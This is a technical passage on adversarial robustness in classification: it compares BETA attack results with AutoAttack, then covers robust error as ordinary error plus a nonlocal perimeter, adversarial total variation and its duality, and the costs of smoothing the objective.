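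BETA did better as a test of robustness. On nine leading robust models, 30 steps of BETA from a single starting point gave accuracies that differed by 0.03 to 0.17 points from those of AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and uses 100 steps and five restarts. But one of AutoAttack's components, which also targets wrong classes individually, did at least as well as BETA on all nine models with the same 30 steps. This supports the choice of objective more than the new algorithm.

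### Robust error as ordinary error plus boundary length

For two classes, one can also describe robust error exactly, without a surrogate. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, treat a classifier as a region A of the input space where it predicts label 1, with label 0 everywhere else. An attacked input is misclassified either because it was already on the wrong side or because it was on the right side but within ε of the boundary. Therefore

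robust error = ordinary error + ε·Per(A),

where ε·Per(A) is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the other region. Dividing this share by ε gives a kind of boundary length. The authors call it a nonlocal perimeter because it depends on the data in a strip around the boundary, not only on the boundary itself.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 between 0.50 and 0.51 and label 0 elsewhere. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no ordinary errors, but with ε = 0.05 an adversary can fool it on every input between 0.45 and 0.56, so its robust error is 11% and its perimeter is 2.2. A classifier that always predicts label 0 has no boundary and a robust error of 1%.

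*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) gives conditions under which adversarial training selects, from the classifiers that are optimal without an attack, the one with the shortest boundary as the adversary's budget ε shrinks to zero.

Bungert and colleagues also give an exact convex version. They replace the region with a function u(x) between 0 and 1 and the perimeter with an adversarial total variation, TV(u). For inputs with label 0, ε·TV(u) counts how far the adversary can raise u, and for inputs with label 1, how far it can lower u. Adding the ordinary loss |u(x) − y| gives

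average of |u(x) − y| + ε·TV(u) = average of max |u(x + δ) − y|.

If u minimises this objective, thresholding u at almost any level between 0 and 1 gives a classifier with the lowest possible robust error. The objective is convex in u, but usually not in the parameters of a network that computes u.

### The exact objective has kinks

In the two-point example, with the labels now written as 0 and 1, let u be ½ + θ at the input 1 and ½ − θ at the input −1. The ordinary loss is ½ for every θ, and the adversary adds |θ|. The exact convex objective is therefore

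½ + |θ|,

which has a kink at its minimum.

*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) describes the slopes at such kinks in general. The maximum of u over a ball equals the highest average of u under any probability distribution on the ball. The adversary can therefore choose a distribution for each input, and these distributions define a random walk with steps of length at most ε. With one walk for each class, TV(u) is the maximum, over all pairs of walks, of an expression linear in u.

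Any pair of walks that attains the maximum gives a subgradient. For label 0, the subgradient is the mass of data where the walk lands minus the mass where it starts, all divided by ε. For label 1, the signs are reversed. At θ = 0 in the example, u is flat, so every walk attains the maximum, and the slopes in θ fill the interval from −1 to 1.

This explicit description holds for continuous functions, but the minimisers of the exact problem generally belong to a larger space that includes functions with jumps. In that space the maximum over walks is usually not attained, and Bungert and Schmitt can describe subgradients only as limits. They suggest that the dual form could lead to primal-dual algorithms, like those used to remove noise from images, that alternate between updating u and updating the walks. Such algorithms don't need a smooth objective because they handle kinks directly.

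Smoothing the objective makes its value less informative about errors. The Moreau envelope with p = 10 replaces |θ| with 5θ² near zero. At θ = 0.05, the exact objective is 0.05 above its minimum, but the smoothed one is only 0.0125 above. With a threshold of ½, the robust error at this θ is 100% whichever objective is used.

A related trade-off exists without an adversary. Frank's 2025 paper cites Frongillo and Waggoner's result that, for a piecewise linear convex loss, the excess error is at most proportional to the excess loss. For convex losses that curve, the best possible guarantee is proportional to the square root of the excess loss. With an excess loss of 0.01, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) guarantees an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best possible, and the smooth logistic loss guarantees one within 14 points.
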